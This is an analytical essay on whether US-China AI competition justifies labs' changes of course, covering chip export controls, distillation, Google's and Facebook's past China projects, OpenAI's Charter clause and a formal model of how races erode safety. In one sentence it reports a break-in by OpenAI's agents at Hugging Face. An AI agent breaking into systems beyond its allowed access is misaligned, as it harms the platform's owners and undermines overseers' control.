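# US–China competition as a justification for AI labs' changes of course

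## What the argument claims and what it has to show

In June 2018, after employees had protested for months against a Pentagon project that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, Google pledged to stay out of many kinds of weapons and surveillance work, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025), Google deleted the pledge from its published AI principles in February 2025 and, when asked about the change, shared a blog post in which it wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development".

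Google's post *Responsible AI* referred to a global competition for AI leadership but didn't mention China or weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was blunter in September 2026, in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Both are examples of the China argument, the claim that an AI company should take some step, or that the government should let it, because otherwise China will gain the lead in AI.

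Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American worry about losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Since then companies and officials have used the argument to support military contracts, lighter regulation, faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data. Some have used it to call for tighter limits on chip sales to China, and others for looser ones. Since the same claim can support opposite policies, its merits depend on the step it is used to justify.

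### Models, chips and copies

Most of the dispute concerns a few companies. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. Their best-known Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Several companies in both countries say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence would far exceed people at that work.

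Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, needed to train a model and run it for customers. American firms such as Nvidia design the best of these chips, so Washington can limit China's access to them. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that sets out one lab's case at length, attributes China's remaining lag mainly to a shortage of compute. However, the controls do not fully cut off access. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. And because the rules cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them, Chinese companies can use the same chips in data centres in Southeast Asia.

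Distillation is another way around the shortage. A developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, copying some of its abilities at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs for distillation.

Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them, including to remove the developer's safeguards. Open weights make it harder to distinguish American products from Chinese ones. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding notes in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the American search company Perplexity offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

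### Five premises

Anyone who uses the China argument to justify a step is committed to five claims:

1. China is close behind the United States in AI and is trying to take the lead.
2. A Chinese lead would do grave harm.
3. The step in question preserves the American lead.
4. No less costly step would do as well.
5. The gain outweighs the risk that the step adds.

The claim about China's position covers both what China can build and what it intends to build, and it could be right about one and wrong about the other. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan, a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American ones. Chan also said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals and public services. Transformer adds that the AI+ Initiative,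 Beijing's most comprehensive plan for AI, never mentions AGI, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise the country's compute, which a state-led attempt at AGI would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they are aiming at AGI, but their budgets are far below those of their American rivals. Anyone making the claim therefore needs measurements of the capability gap and separate evidence of intentions from Chinese plans and spending. Those intentions may also change in response to what Americans say. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold.

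Anthropic's strongest argument that a Chinese lead would be harmful concerns repression. Authoritarian governments have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and enforcement, and powerful AI could remove that dependence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also claims that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would be in a position "to militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard (2026), who quotes the passage in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the argument leaves out steps between having a better model and achieving military domination. Different countries may lead in benchmark scores, robotics, cyber defence and factory deployment. Bauschard wants evidence of a specific capability that the other side cannot counter, that works reliably outside a test, and that lasts beyond the next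 model release.

The argument therefore depends heavily on how quickly a model advantage becomes a military one. Anthropic expects a government to field new capabilities "in weeks, not years". Ding replies in ChinAI that electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding also points out that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, which counts against the idea that China would put an equal model to better use. The historical comparison is weaker if AI speeds up its own development. Ding allows that possibility, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says this has been under way since roughly the summer of 2026. Even if models improve faster, armies and ministries must still reorganise around them, and no one has yet measured how long that takes with systems of this kind.

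The claim that a step preserves the lead needs causal evidence of how many months ahead the United States would be with the step and without it. Part of any gain will leak to rivals. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri rejects the assumption of a "durable lead", arguing that AI capabilities spread within months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil the models, steal their parameters or copy the underlying methods. Where that is possible, a lab that speeds up its own progress also speeds up its rivals' progress.

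The claim that no smaller sacrifice would work requires a comparison with the alternatives, which speakers seldom offer. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. If he is right, a company that wants to drop a safeguard to protect the US lead has to explain why better enforcement of chip rules would not work instead. Parrack suggests another alternative. With about nine times China's compute, American labs could match Chinese research speed using a fraction of their capacity and spend the rest on safety and security.

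The last premise compares two dangers, and here the China argument has a serious safety case behind it. Asked by ChinaTalk how he could favour a contest with China after warning about racing, Amodei answered that the worst position is one in which the two countries are neck and neck, because then nothing restrains either of them. On this view, a comfortable lead leaves room for caution. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead produces safer outcomes. Bauschard cites a warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan before the advantage became durable. The step itself may also add risk at home. Parrack notes that safety failures, including a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, had set at least one frontier lab back by weeks to months by the autumn of 2026. Anyone who claims a net gain should give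 at least a rough estimate of both dangers.

A company that opposes a law on safety testing because Chinese models are only months behind may be right about the gap, but that alone does not show that the law would narrow it much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a ten-to-one American advantage in compute and looks at bills that require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic capabilities. The testing might cost $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a next-generation model. People at AI labs suggested ten times that, or 1%, once staff time and delay were included, and a later round of rules might add another 1%. With 2% added to its costs, the United States could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times.

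China is as close as the company said, but defeating the law preserves almost none of the lead. Stopping smuggling would be cheaper and preserve more of it. By the projections that Astral Codex Ten cites, smuggling alone cuts the American advantage in newly added compute from 31 to one to 10 to one. The size of the gap doesn't tell us what China would do with a lead, or whether saving 2% justifies less testing, which depends on how dangerous untested models are. The result would be different for a more burdensome rule. One that doubled the cost of training would cut the ratio to five to one, and Astral Codex Ten concedes that laws burdening the schools, hospitals and small firms that use AI could do damage that a compute ratio doesn't measure.

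### First to AGI, or the world on American technology

People who agree that America must stay ahead often disagree about what it should be ahead in. In one version of the argument, the goal is to build AGI first, because whoever does so gains a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes this view, attributes it to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says "the free world's very survival" is at stake, and to the 2024 report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advised Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. On this view, a few months can matter enormously, and selling advanced chips to China is close to self-defeating.

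In the other version, the contest is over technology diffusion, the spread of AI through economies and across the world. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is the whole set of chips, data centres, models and applications. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed imminent AGI as a distraction. On this view, every chip sold abroad extends American influence, and Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

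Each version of the argument needs different evidence. Beijing's lack of interest in AGI weakens the case for a sprint to AGI but not the case about diffusion, because Chinese policy openly aims to spread AI through the economy. Someone defending the diffusion version needs figures on adoption and foreign markets, and a gap of a few months between the best American and Chinese models is weak evidence about either.

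Many speakers combine the two. Anthropic names four fronts (the most capable models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political resilience), ranks the models first, and rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. This position is coherent, but someone who holds it can easily defend a step on one front with evidence from another, for instance by citing Chinese sales in poorer countries as a reason to train a larger model in Texas.

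### Interest and truth

Companies that make the China argument usually stand to gain from it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who calls the race story "a fiction" in its origins, observes that many of its promoters benefit through investment, permissive regulation and influence (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Chinese state media make the same charge. After Amodei called a Chinese lead a grave danger, Global Times responded with *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

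Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would profit if export controls held them back. But it would profit whether or not a Chinese lead endangered anyone, so its profit is not evidence either way. Nvidia, which argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", earns money from the opposite policy. If having an interest in a claim made it false, both companies would be wrong about chip exports, and so would China's state newspaper. People can also acquire a financial interest in a claim because they already believe it. Aschenbrenner published an essay predicting an enormous build-out of chips and power, then started a fund to invest in it, as someone who believed the prediction might.

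A speaker's interest does affect how much weight their word carries. Testimony is informative to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to give it if it were false. If a company would warn about China whether or not the warning was true, because warning brings contracts or lighter rules, its listeners have almost no reason to change their minds and must look for evidence elsewhere. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report recounted by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

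A lab's behaviour is therefore worth watching when acting on the argument would lose it money. A company that gives up revenue to act on its stated view of China probably holds that view, and a frontier lab may know things that outsiders do not, such as who is trying to distil its models. Chhabra gave the Senate the example of restrictions that Anthropic adopted in September 2025 and that, by Chhabra's account, no other frontier lab had matched. Turning away customers loses revenue, but it may also keep a company's models away from competitors who would copy them, so even this case is not a clean test of sincerity. Nor would sincerity show that the view is accurate, since a firm can give up revenue because of a mistaken belief.

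Inconsistency is also informative, but only if the critic has identified which version of the argument a person holds. Astral Codex Ten accuses Sacks of opposing safety rules in the name of the race while working to loosen chip controls, a change that would shrink the American lead in compute far more than the rules would. The charge is fair against someone who wants America to reach AGI first, but Sacks wants the world to run on American technology, and selling chips serves that goal. A better test of his position would be whether he supports a measure that helps American chipmakers now but loses foreign markets to Chinese suppliers later.

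## Before the race: American technology firms in pursuit of the Chinese market, 2006–2019

For most of the decade before competition with China became a common argument, the largest American internet companies wanted to operate there, which required accepting censorship. In 2017, the year Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about China, Google announced an AI research centre in Beijing. Facebook, which China had blocked since 2009, was still trying to get back in.

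### Google

From 2006 to 2010 Google ran a search engine in China that left out results the government had banned. It was unpopular in Washington from the start. Representative Chris Smith said at a House hearing in February 2006 that the company had become "evil's accomplice", according to the investigative news site The Intercept.

In January 2010 Google disclosed that a cyberattack originating in China had hit it and more than twenty other American companies. Its investigators had also found that outsiders were routinely getting into the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists. In *Google's new approach to China*, Drummond (2010), the company's chief legal officer, warned that Google might have to close its Chinese site and possibly its Chinese offices. In March Google stopped censoring its Chinese site and redirected mainland users to an uncensored service in Hong Kong. Chinese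 officials had been "crystal clear" that self-censorship was a legal requirement, according to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010). Google still planned to keep its research work and a sales team in the country. In June officials threatened to revoke its operating licence. Google responded by replacing the automatic redirect with a landing page that linked to the Hong Kong site, according to Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010).

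Sundar Pichai became Google's chief executive in October 2015 and wanted the company to return to China. "We want to be in China serving Chinese users," he told a conference in June 2016. The Intercept (2018) reported that he and a few other executives began discussing a new censored search engine that year, and that engineers started on a prototype, code-named Dragonfly, in early 2017. In December 2017 Pichai met Wang Huning, one of President Xi Jinping's closest advisers. Google announced its Beijing AI centre the same month, less than six months after China published its national AI plan.

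Dragonfly was an Android app that would have removed banned websites, including those of the BBC and Wikipedia, from the first page of results and returned nothing for blacklisted searches. The blacklist contained thousands of words and phrases, among them "human rights", "student protest" and "Nobel Prize". Google planned to run the service as a joint venture with another company. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about it.

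In exchange, Google would have gained access to more than 750 million internet users. Ben Gomes, its head of search, told the Dragonfly team in July 2018 that China was "arguably the most interesting market in the world today" and that Google would learn things there that it didn't know, according to a leaked transcript quoted by the South China Morning Post. He hoped to launch in six to nine months. The Intercept (2018) reported that the team heard the main obstacle was the US–China trade war, which had slowed talks with the officials whose approval Google needed. Gomes wanted the app ready to launch at short notice in case "suddenly the world changes".

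The project became public in August 2018. Several employees resigned and hundreds signed a petition against it. Google said Dragonfly was only an exploration, but the BBC pointed out in *Leak chips away at Google's secrecy on China* that this was hard to reconcile with what Gomes had told the team. In October, Vice President Mike Pence called on the company to "immediately end development" of the app (quoted in Gallagher, 2018, *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google’s Official Story on China*).

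An internal dispute over privacy did the most damage to Dragonfly. It arose from engineers' use of 265.com, a Beijing-based web directory, to help draw up the project's blacklists. In December The Intercept (2018) reported, citing two sources, that the dispute had effectively ended work on the search engine. Google's vice president of public policy, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate hearing in July 2019 that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly, but he did not entirely rule it out for the future, according to Fox News' *Sen. Hawley leaves Google executive searching for answers on alleged conservative censorship*.

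### Facebook

Facebook had no Chinese service, and Mark Zuckerberg set out to win permission for one. He learned Mandarin and lectured in it, went jogging in Beijing's smog, and posed for photographs with Xi and with Lu Wei, then the head of Chinese internet regulation. Quartz's April 2018 article *Zuckerberg's talking points* also mentions reports that Facebook had been developing software to censor posts by geographic area.

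The most detailed account of what Facebook was willing to concede came seven years later from Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy until the company fired her in 2017. She testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025, and Lima-Strong published the exchanges in *Transcript* (2025). She said the effort to enter China was called Project Aldrin and that Zuckerberg led it personally. According to her, Facebook staff briefed Chinese officials from 2015 on AI, facial recognition and the design of data centres, and part of the pitch was that Facebook could help China stop relying on American suppliers such as Cisco and IBM.

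Wynn-Williams also described the censorship tool, which would automatically send any post that reached 10,000 views to a "chief editor" for review. The editor could also shut down the whole service in a region such as Xinjiang, or restrict it around the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Chinese officials tested the tool and asked for changes. She said Facebook had switched on the view counters in Hong Kong and Taiwan, where people already used its service.

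Internal messages support some of her account. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, displayed messages in which staff planned to block whatever China blocked and called this a "good way to build trust". Another described a deal in which Facebook would give the Chinese government access to Chinese users' data, including that of people in Hong Kong, in return for permission to operate. The messages are good evidence of what Facebook was prepared to do, but they don't establish that it handed over any data, and the mainland service never opened. The claim about Hong Kong and Taiwan is more serious because it concerns people who were using Facebook at the time, but the public evidence for it is mostly her testimony.

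Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, said the testimony was "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", according to Ortutay (2025), in *Meta whistleblower claims tech giant built $18 billion business by aiding China*. It added that Zuckerberg's interest in China had been public for a decade and that "we do not operate our services in China today". That last statement covers only the present, so it could be true even if the company had built the tool Wynn-Williams described. She called it a lie and pointed to an $18.3 billion Chinese business. The two claims are easier to reconcile than either side suggested, because Chinese companies buy a great deal of advertising aimed at Facebook's users in other countries.

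Wynn-Williams had reasons to be hostile to Meta, which had obtained an arbitrator's order that stopped her from promoting her memoir, and she was facing heavy damages. But she was testifying under oath about meetings and documents from her own years at the company. Her claims about later events are much weaker. In her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she said that DeepSeek's model and Alibaba's Qwen 3 were built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and would not have been possible without it. Part of her evidence is an Amazon page about "distilled Llama models", which are versions of Llama that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own model, R1. In that case, the abilities passed from the Chinese model to the American one.

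### Microsoft

Microsoft had been in China longer than either company and attracted less attention there. In 1998 it opened a research laboratory in Beijing, now known as Microsoft Research Asia, which it kept running throughout this period. In 2015 four researchers there devised residual networks, a way of connecting a neural network's layers that lets researchers train much deeper networks. Today's large language models still use the technique. Microsoft also kept a censored version of its search engine, Bing, available in China after Google pulled out.

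It is harder to say what Microsoft conceded through the laboratory. Former members took senior posts at Alibaba and Baidu, so the laboratory helped train the managers of companies that American labs now describe as rivals. But its researchers published their most important work openly, and American companies used it as freely as Chinese ones did. People who see the contest as a race to build the strongest model first will consider the laboratory a mistake, while those who see AI research as a resource both countries share will judge it more favorably.

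### The turn in 2018 and 2019

On 10 April 2018 Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate to explain how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked which new laws would help, Zuckerberg suggested clearer explanations of how companies use data and more control for users. He also said that companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that the rules must leave room to innovate, "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors", according to the U.S. Congress hearing record. Later he called Chinese internet companies a "strategic and competitive threat".

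A photographer captured the notes Mark Zuckerberg brought to his testimony. If a senator proposed breaking up Facebook, he planned to reply that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018). Transformer treats the testimony as an early case of a technology company using the race with China to head off regulation.

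Zuckerberg's argument about face recognition was half right. China had three billion-dollar companies that specialised in the technology, and the United States had none. However, Quartz attributed much of their success to the backing of a government that was using face recognition to watch the public. Changing the rules on when Facebook must ask its users for consent would not have taken that customer away from the Chinese companies or given American companies a similar one. Zuckerberg's argument depended on consent rules being the reason American firms were behind, but he didn't try to show that they were. The argument in his notes was more plausible, since a break-up could reduce the money a company has for research, but it assumed that one large company would compete with China better than several smaller ones.

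In July 2018 Zuckerberg told an interviewer that Facebook was "a long time away from doing anything" in China, and a week later the Washington Post reported that the company had registered a new Chinese subsidiary. Senators asked about this, and Facebook replied in its *Questions for the Record* (2018) that it had made no decisions about the conditions for a future service. So for at least part of 2018 the company was citing Chinese competition to Congress while keeping open the possibility of entering the Chinese market.

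The pressure on Google came from outside. In July 2019 the investor Peter Thiel attacked the company for working in China after it had left a Pentagon project, and claimed that Chinese agents had infiltrated it. The Independent reported that President Trump said he would "take a look" at whether Google had committed treason. Bhatia denied the allegation of infiltration. TechNode (2019) noted that others had also criticised Google for letting contracts with the US government lapse while it pursued a larger presence in China. Thiel was not a neutral critic, since he had co-founded Palantir, which sells software to the military, and had sat on Facebook's board throughout its efforts to win over Beijing.

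The complaint about a double standard had some basis. Google had turned down further work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme, and had an AI centre in Beijing. But this didn't show that the company preferred China's government to America's, since employees protested against both Maven and Dragonfly within months of each other, and Google abandoned both. Thiel's attack nevertheless made research in China look like a question of loyalty, and gave American companies with business there a political reason to sound tougher on China.

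### What the firms learned, and what they could no longer get

A company that once courted Beijing and now warns about it might say it learned what the Chinese state was doing. A sceptic would reply that the company found the market closed and had nothing left to lose by speaking out.

Google's withdrawal in 2010 is the best evidence of learning. The company stopped censoring its working Chinese site after discovering intrusions into activists' email, at the risk of losing the business. But in 2017 it still knew about those intrusions, and the Chinese state had become more repressive. A cybersecurity law passed in 2016 had strengthened censorship and surveillance, according to Human Rights Watch. Google built Dragonfly anyway. When the project ended, Beijing had yet to approve it, the trade war was dragging on, and the company's own staff were in revolt over what they had learned about Google.

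When Zuckerberg raised Chinese competition in his April 2018 testimony, Congress had begun considering new rules for Facebook. That fits the timing better than either the closed market or learning does, although one hearing is weak evidence of a motive. China had shut Facebook out nine years earlier, so the closed market can't explain why he raised the subject then. Nor can what Facebook had learned about China easily explain it, because the company set up a subsidiary there three months later.

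Zuckerberg's Senate testimony can be read more charitably. He said that Chinese companies were strong competitors, and a company can believe that and still want to sell in China, as carmakers do. He would have contradicted himself only if he had called the Chinese state a danger while offering to help it. If Wynn-Williams is right about the pitch to replace Cisco and IBM, Facebook came close to that, because it offered to strengthen the industry that Zuckerberg later told senators to worry about.

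The clearest way to tell whether a company changed its mind about China or was shut out would be to see how it responds when China offers it a way back in. A company that had changed its mind would refuse. Gomes's instructions show that Google would have accepted in July 2018. Internal records from before a company changed its position would also help, since they would show whether executives were discussing surveillance or licences. The messages that Hawley displayed are such records, but Wynn-Williams left Facebook in 2017, before its position changed.

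Comparing firms with different access to China favours the sceptic, because the companies with the most Chinese business left to protect have been the slowest to conclude that they should give it up. Microsoft knew as much about Chinese censorship as Google did, yet it kept its laboratory and its search engine there. Nvidia still wants to sell its chips in China. This pattern isn't proof, since two boards can weigh the same facts differently.

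None of this history applies to OpenAI, founded in 2015, or Anthropic, founded in 2021. Neither had a Chinese business comparable to the ones Google and Facebook pursued, so the charge that they discovered the Chinese threat only after China had turned them away is false. Altman was already warning about China in 2017, before OpenAI had a commercial product, so the warning did not lose the company any Chinese customers.

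## Promises to avoid a race, 2015–2023

OpenAI had made public promises about racing, though it had no Chinese business to protect. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit that its founders presented as a safer alternative to Google. That May, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose a "Manhattan Project" for AI, after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the New Yorker writer Andrew Marantz said the comparison required an enemy, which was Google in a commercial setting and China in a national security one.

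Promising to put safety ahead of speed also helped OpenAI hire. Marantz said that Ilya Sutskever, one of the field's leading researchers, turned down $6 million a year at Google to join. The promise therefore served OpenAI's interests in 2015, much as warnings about China did later.

### The Charter clause

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, saying it was concerned about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety ...". It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". It would work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

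That is an unusual promise for a company, but it left OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI named no outside judge of whether a rival was safety-conscious and gave no method for estimating the rival's chance of success. It also didn't define "assisting", which could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over its computers.

The Charter's wording did not exclude a Chinese project. But OpenAI could decide that a project was not value-aligned, in which case the promise did not apply. Someone who believed that any Chinese lab would misuse AGI could agree to the Charter and still want to beat China to AGI. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because OpenAI believed advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. Together, the two commitments meant that OpenAI would compete at the frontier until a project it trusted got clearly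 ahead.

When OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, Dario Amodei, then a senior figure at the company, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving the clause at the top, and Altman agreed. According to New Yorker passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Amodei then found that the contract let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he doesn't remember this. OpenAI could still have helped a rival in other ways, but a merger, the most complete form of help, now needed Microsoft's consent.

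The vagueness of the clause's trigger also mattered. In June 2025 Altman wrote of superintelligence that "the takeoff has started". The New Yorker described this as arguably the point at which OpenAI might stop competing and start helping. OpenAI kept competing, and in 2026 it removed the clause.

### Why a race makes teams careless

The reasoning behind such a promise is older than OpenAI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set it out as a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability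 *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At zero enmity a team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is large, differences in skill usually decide the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

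Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All *n* teams are then in the same position and settle on the same safety level. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, rather than watching a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is the added chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases come up one time in *n*, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

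*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

When *µ* is 1 and two teams regard each other's success as a catastrophe, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the safety level drops to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to care how safe its own AI would be, while the reward for lowering safety stays the same. Halving the enmity eliminates the danger with two teams and reduces it to 60% with five.

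Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With *µ* still at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

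More information makes the outcome worse in every row, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. Adding teams also makes the outcome worse in every case shown here, but the model has an exception when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

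The case in which every team knows every other team's capability is closest to the present, when labs publish benchmark scores within days of finishing a model. In that case, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes 30% of the possible precautions and runs a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader that is a full point ahead can take all of them. Amodei later made the same point about the danger of the United States and China being neck and neck. This model of the race therefore gives a reason for labs to promise not to race, but also a reason to want one of them far ahead. It would also support chip controls if they reduced the second team's capability.

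The model gives much less support to a company that drops a safeguard to stay ahead. The lead that allows a team to be cautious is a lead in capability, measured before subtracting the effect of precautions. A team that moves ahead by being less careful can't become more careful again without giving up that gain. The company could say that it will restore the safeguard once it is further ahead, but the model has only one round, so it can't be used to predict whether the company would.

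The model makes other simplifications. It has a single prize, which fits the belief that the first AGI confers a decisive strategic advantage, but not a contest over who sells the most AI abroad. All the teams are equally hostile to one another, whereas OpenAI might mind losing to Google much less than losing to a lab in Beijing. Losing teams can do no harm, although a carelessly built AI system that comes second could still cause a disaster.

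The Charter clause fits the model well, because the best way Armstrong and his co-authors could find to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge. How much the clause would have achieved depends on when OpenAI acted on it. In the model, if one of five hostile teams that know nothing about each other's capability joins another, the chance of disaster falls only from 80% to 75%, whereas a merger of the last two teams ends the race. The clause would therefore have been most valuable when OpenAI was one of the last two serious contenders, which is also when OpenAI would have given up the most by honouring it.

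### The risks of talking about a race

Enmity is fixed in the model, but in practice people argue each other into it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the dangers of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. They wrote the paper in November 2017, a few months after China published its national AI plan. They warned that either the narrative or a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They also asked how AI researchers could respond, and looked for ways to describe the development of powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best paper award at the conference where they presented it.

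They acknowledged that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy", such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing ambitious goals. In *AGI*, the slides for a 2019 talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh listed several separate contests, including those over talent, business applications and emerging markets, and noted that competition can drive innovation. By 2026 he had become more critical. Transformer quotes him calling the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

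Others made similar arguments about governments. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead governments to rush to deploy unsafe systems, not that the country would fall behind. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites earlier work by Geist and Lohn, who expected errors to be most likely just after AI makes a new military capability possible, before anyone has much experience with it. A government that feels threatened has a reason not to wait for that period to pass. Chatham House (2023) added that states might set aside ethical rules altogether if an advantage seemed urgent enough, or keep them only as a means of getting ahead.

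These arguments about incentives are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them. Transformer reported one anecdote from a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The White House published its AI Action Plan during the conference, and the plan's first line described a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. One remark can't show how much difference the wording made. Keeping quiet is also risky, because a government that doesn't know a rival is rushing towards a dangerous capability can't prepare or negotiate. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument does support requiring stronger evidence from anyone who raises the alarm, since a false alarm could help start the race it describes.

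### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023

In February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI repeated its promise in an essay called *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It listed the Charter clause, a cap on investors' returns and control by a nonprofit among the arrangements that kept its incentives in line with a good outcome. OpenAI also went further than the Charter, writing that it might at some point be important for the most advanced developers to get independent reviews before training new systems and to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for them. It added that coordination "to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important too.

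These were proposals for what several developers might do together. OpenAI didn't offer to slow down by itself, and it gave no date or measurement for deciding when a critical juncture had arrived. The essay also contains the central fear of the China argument. After warning that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's, could do grievous harm, OpenAI added that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too". It named no country and drew no conclusion about speed. But a reader who accepted both warnings had a reason to slow down and a reason not to let China catch up, and OpenAI didn't say which should take priority if they conflicted.

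Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 to found Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), rapid progress might set off "competitive races that could lead corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems". Anthropic generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research, and began to release Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

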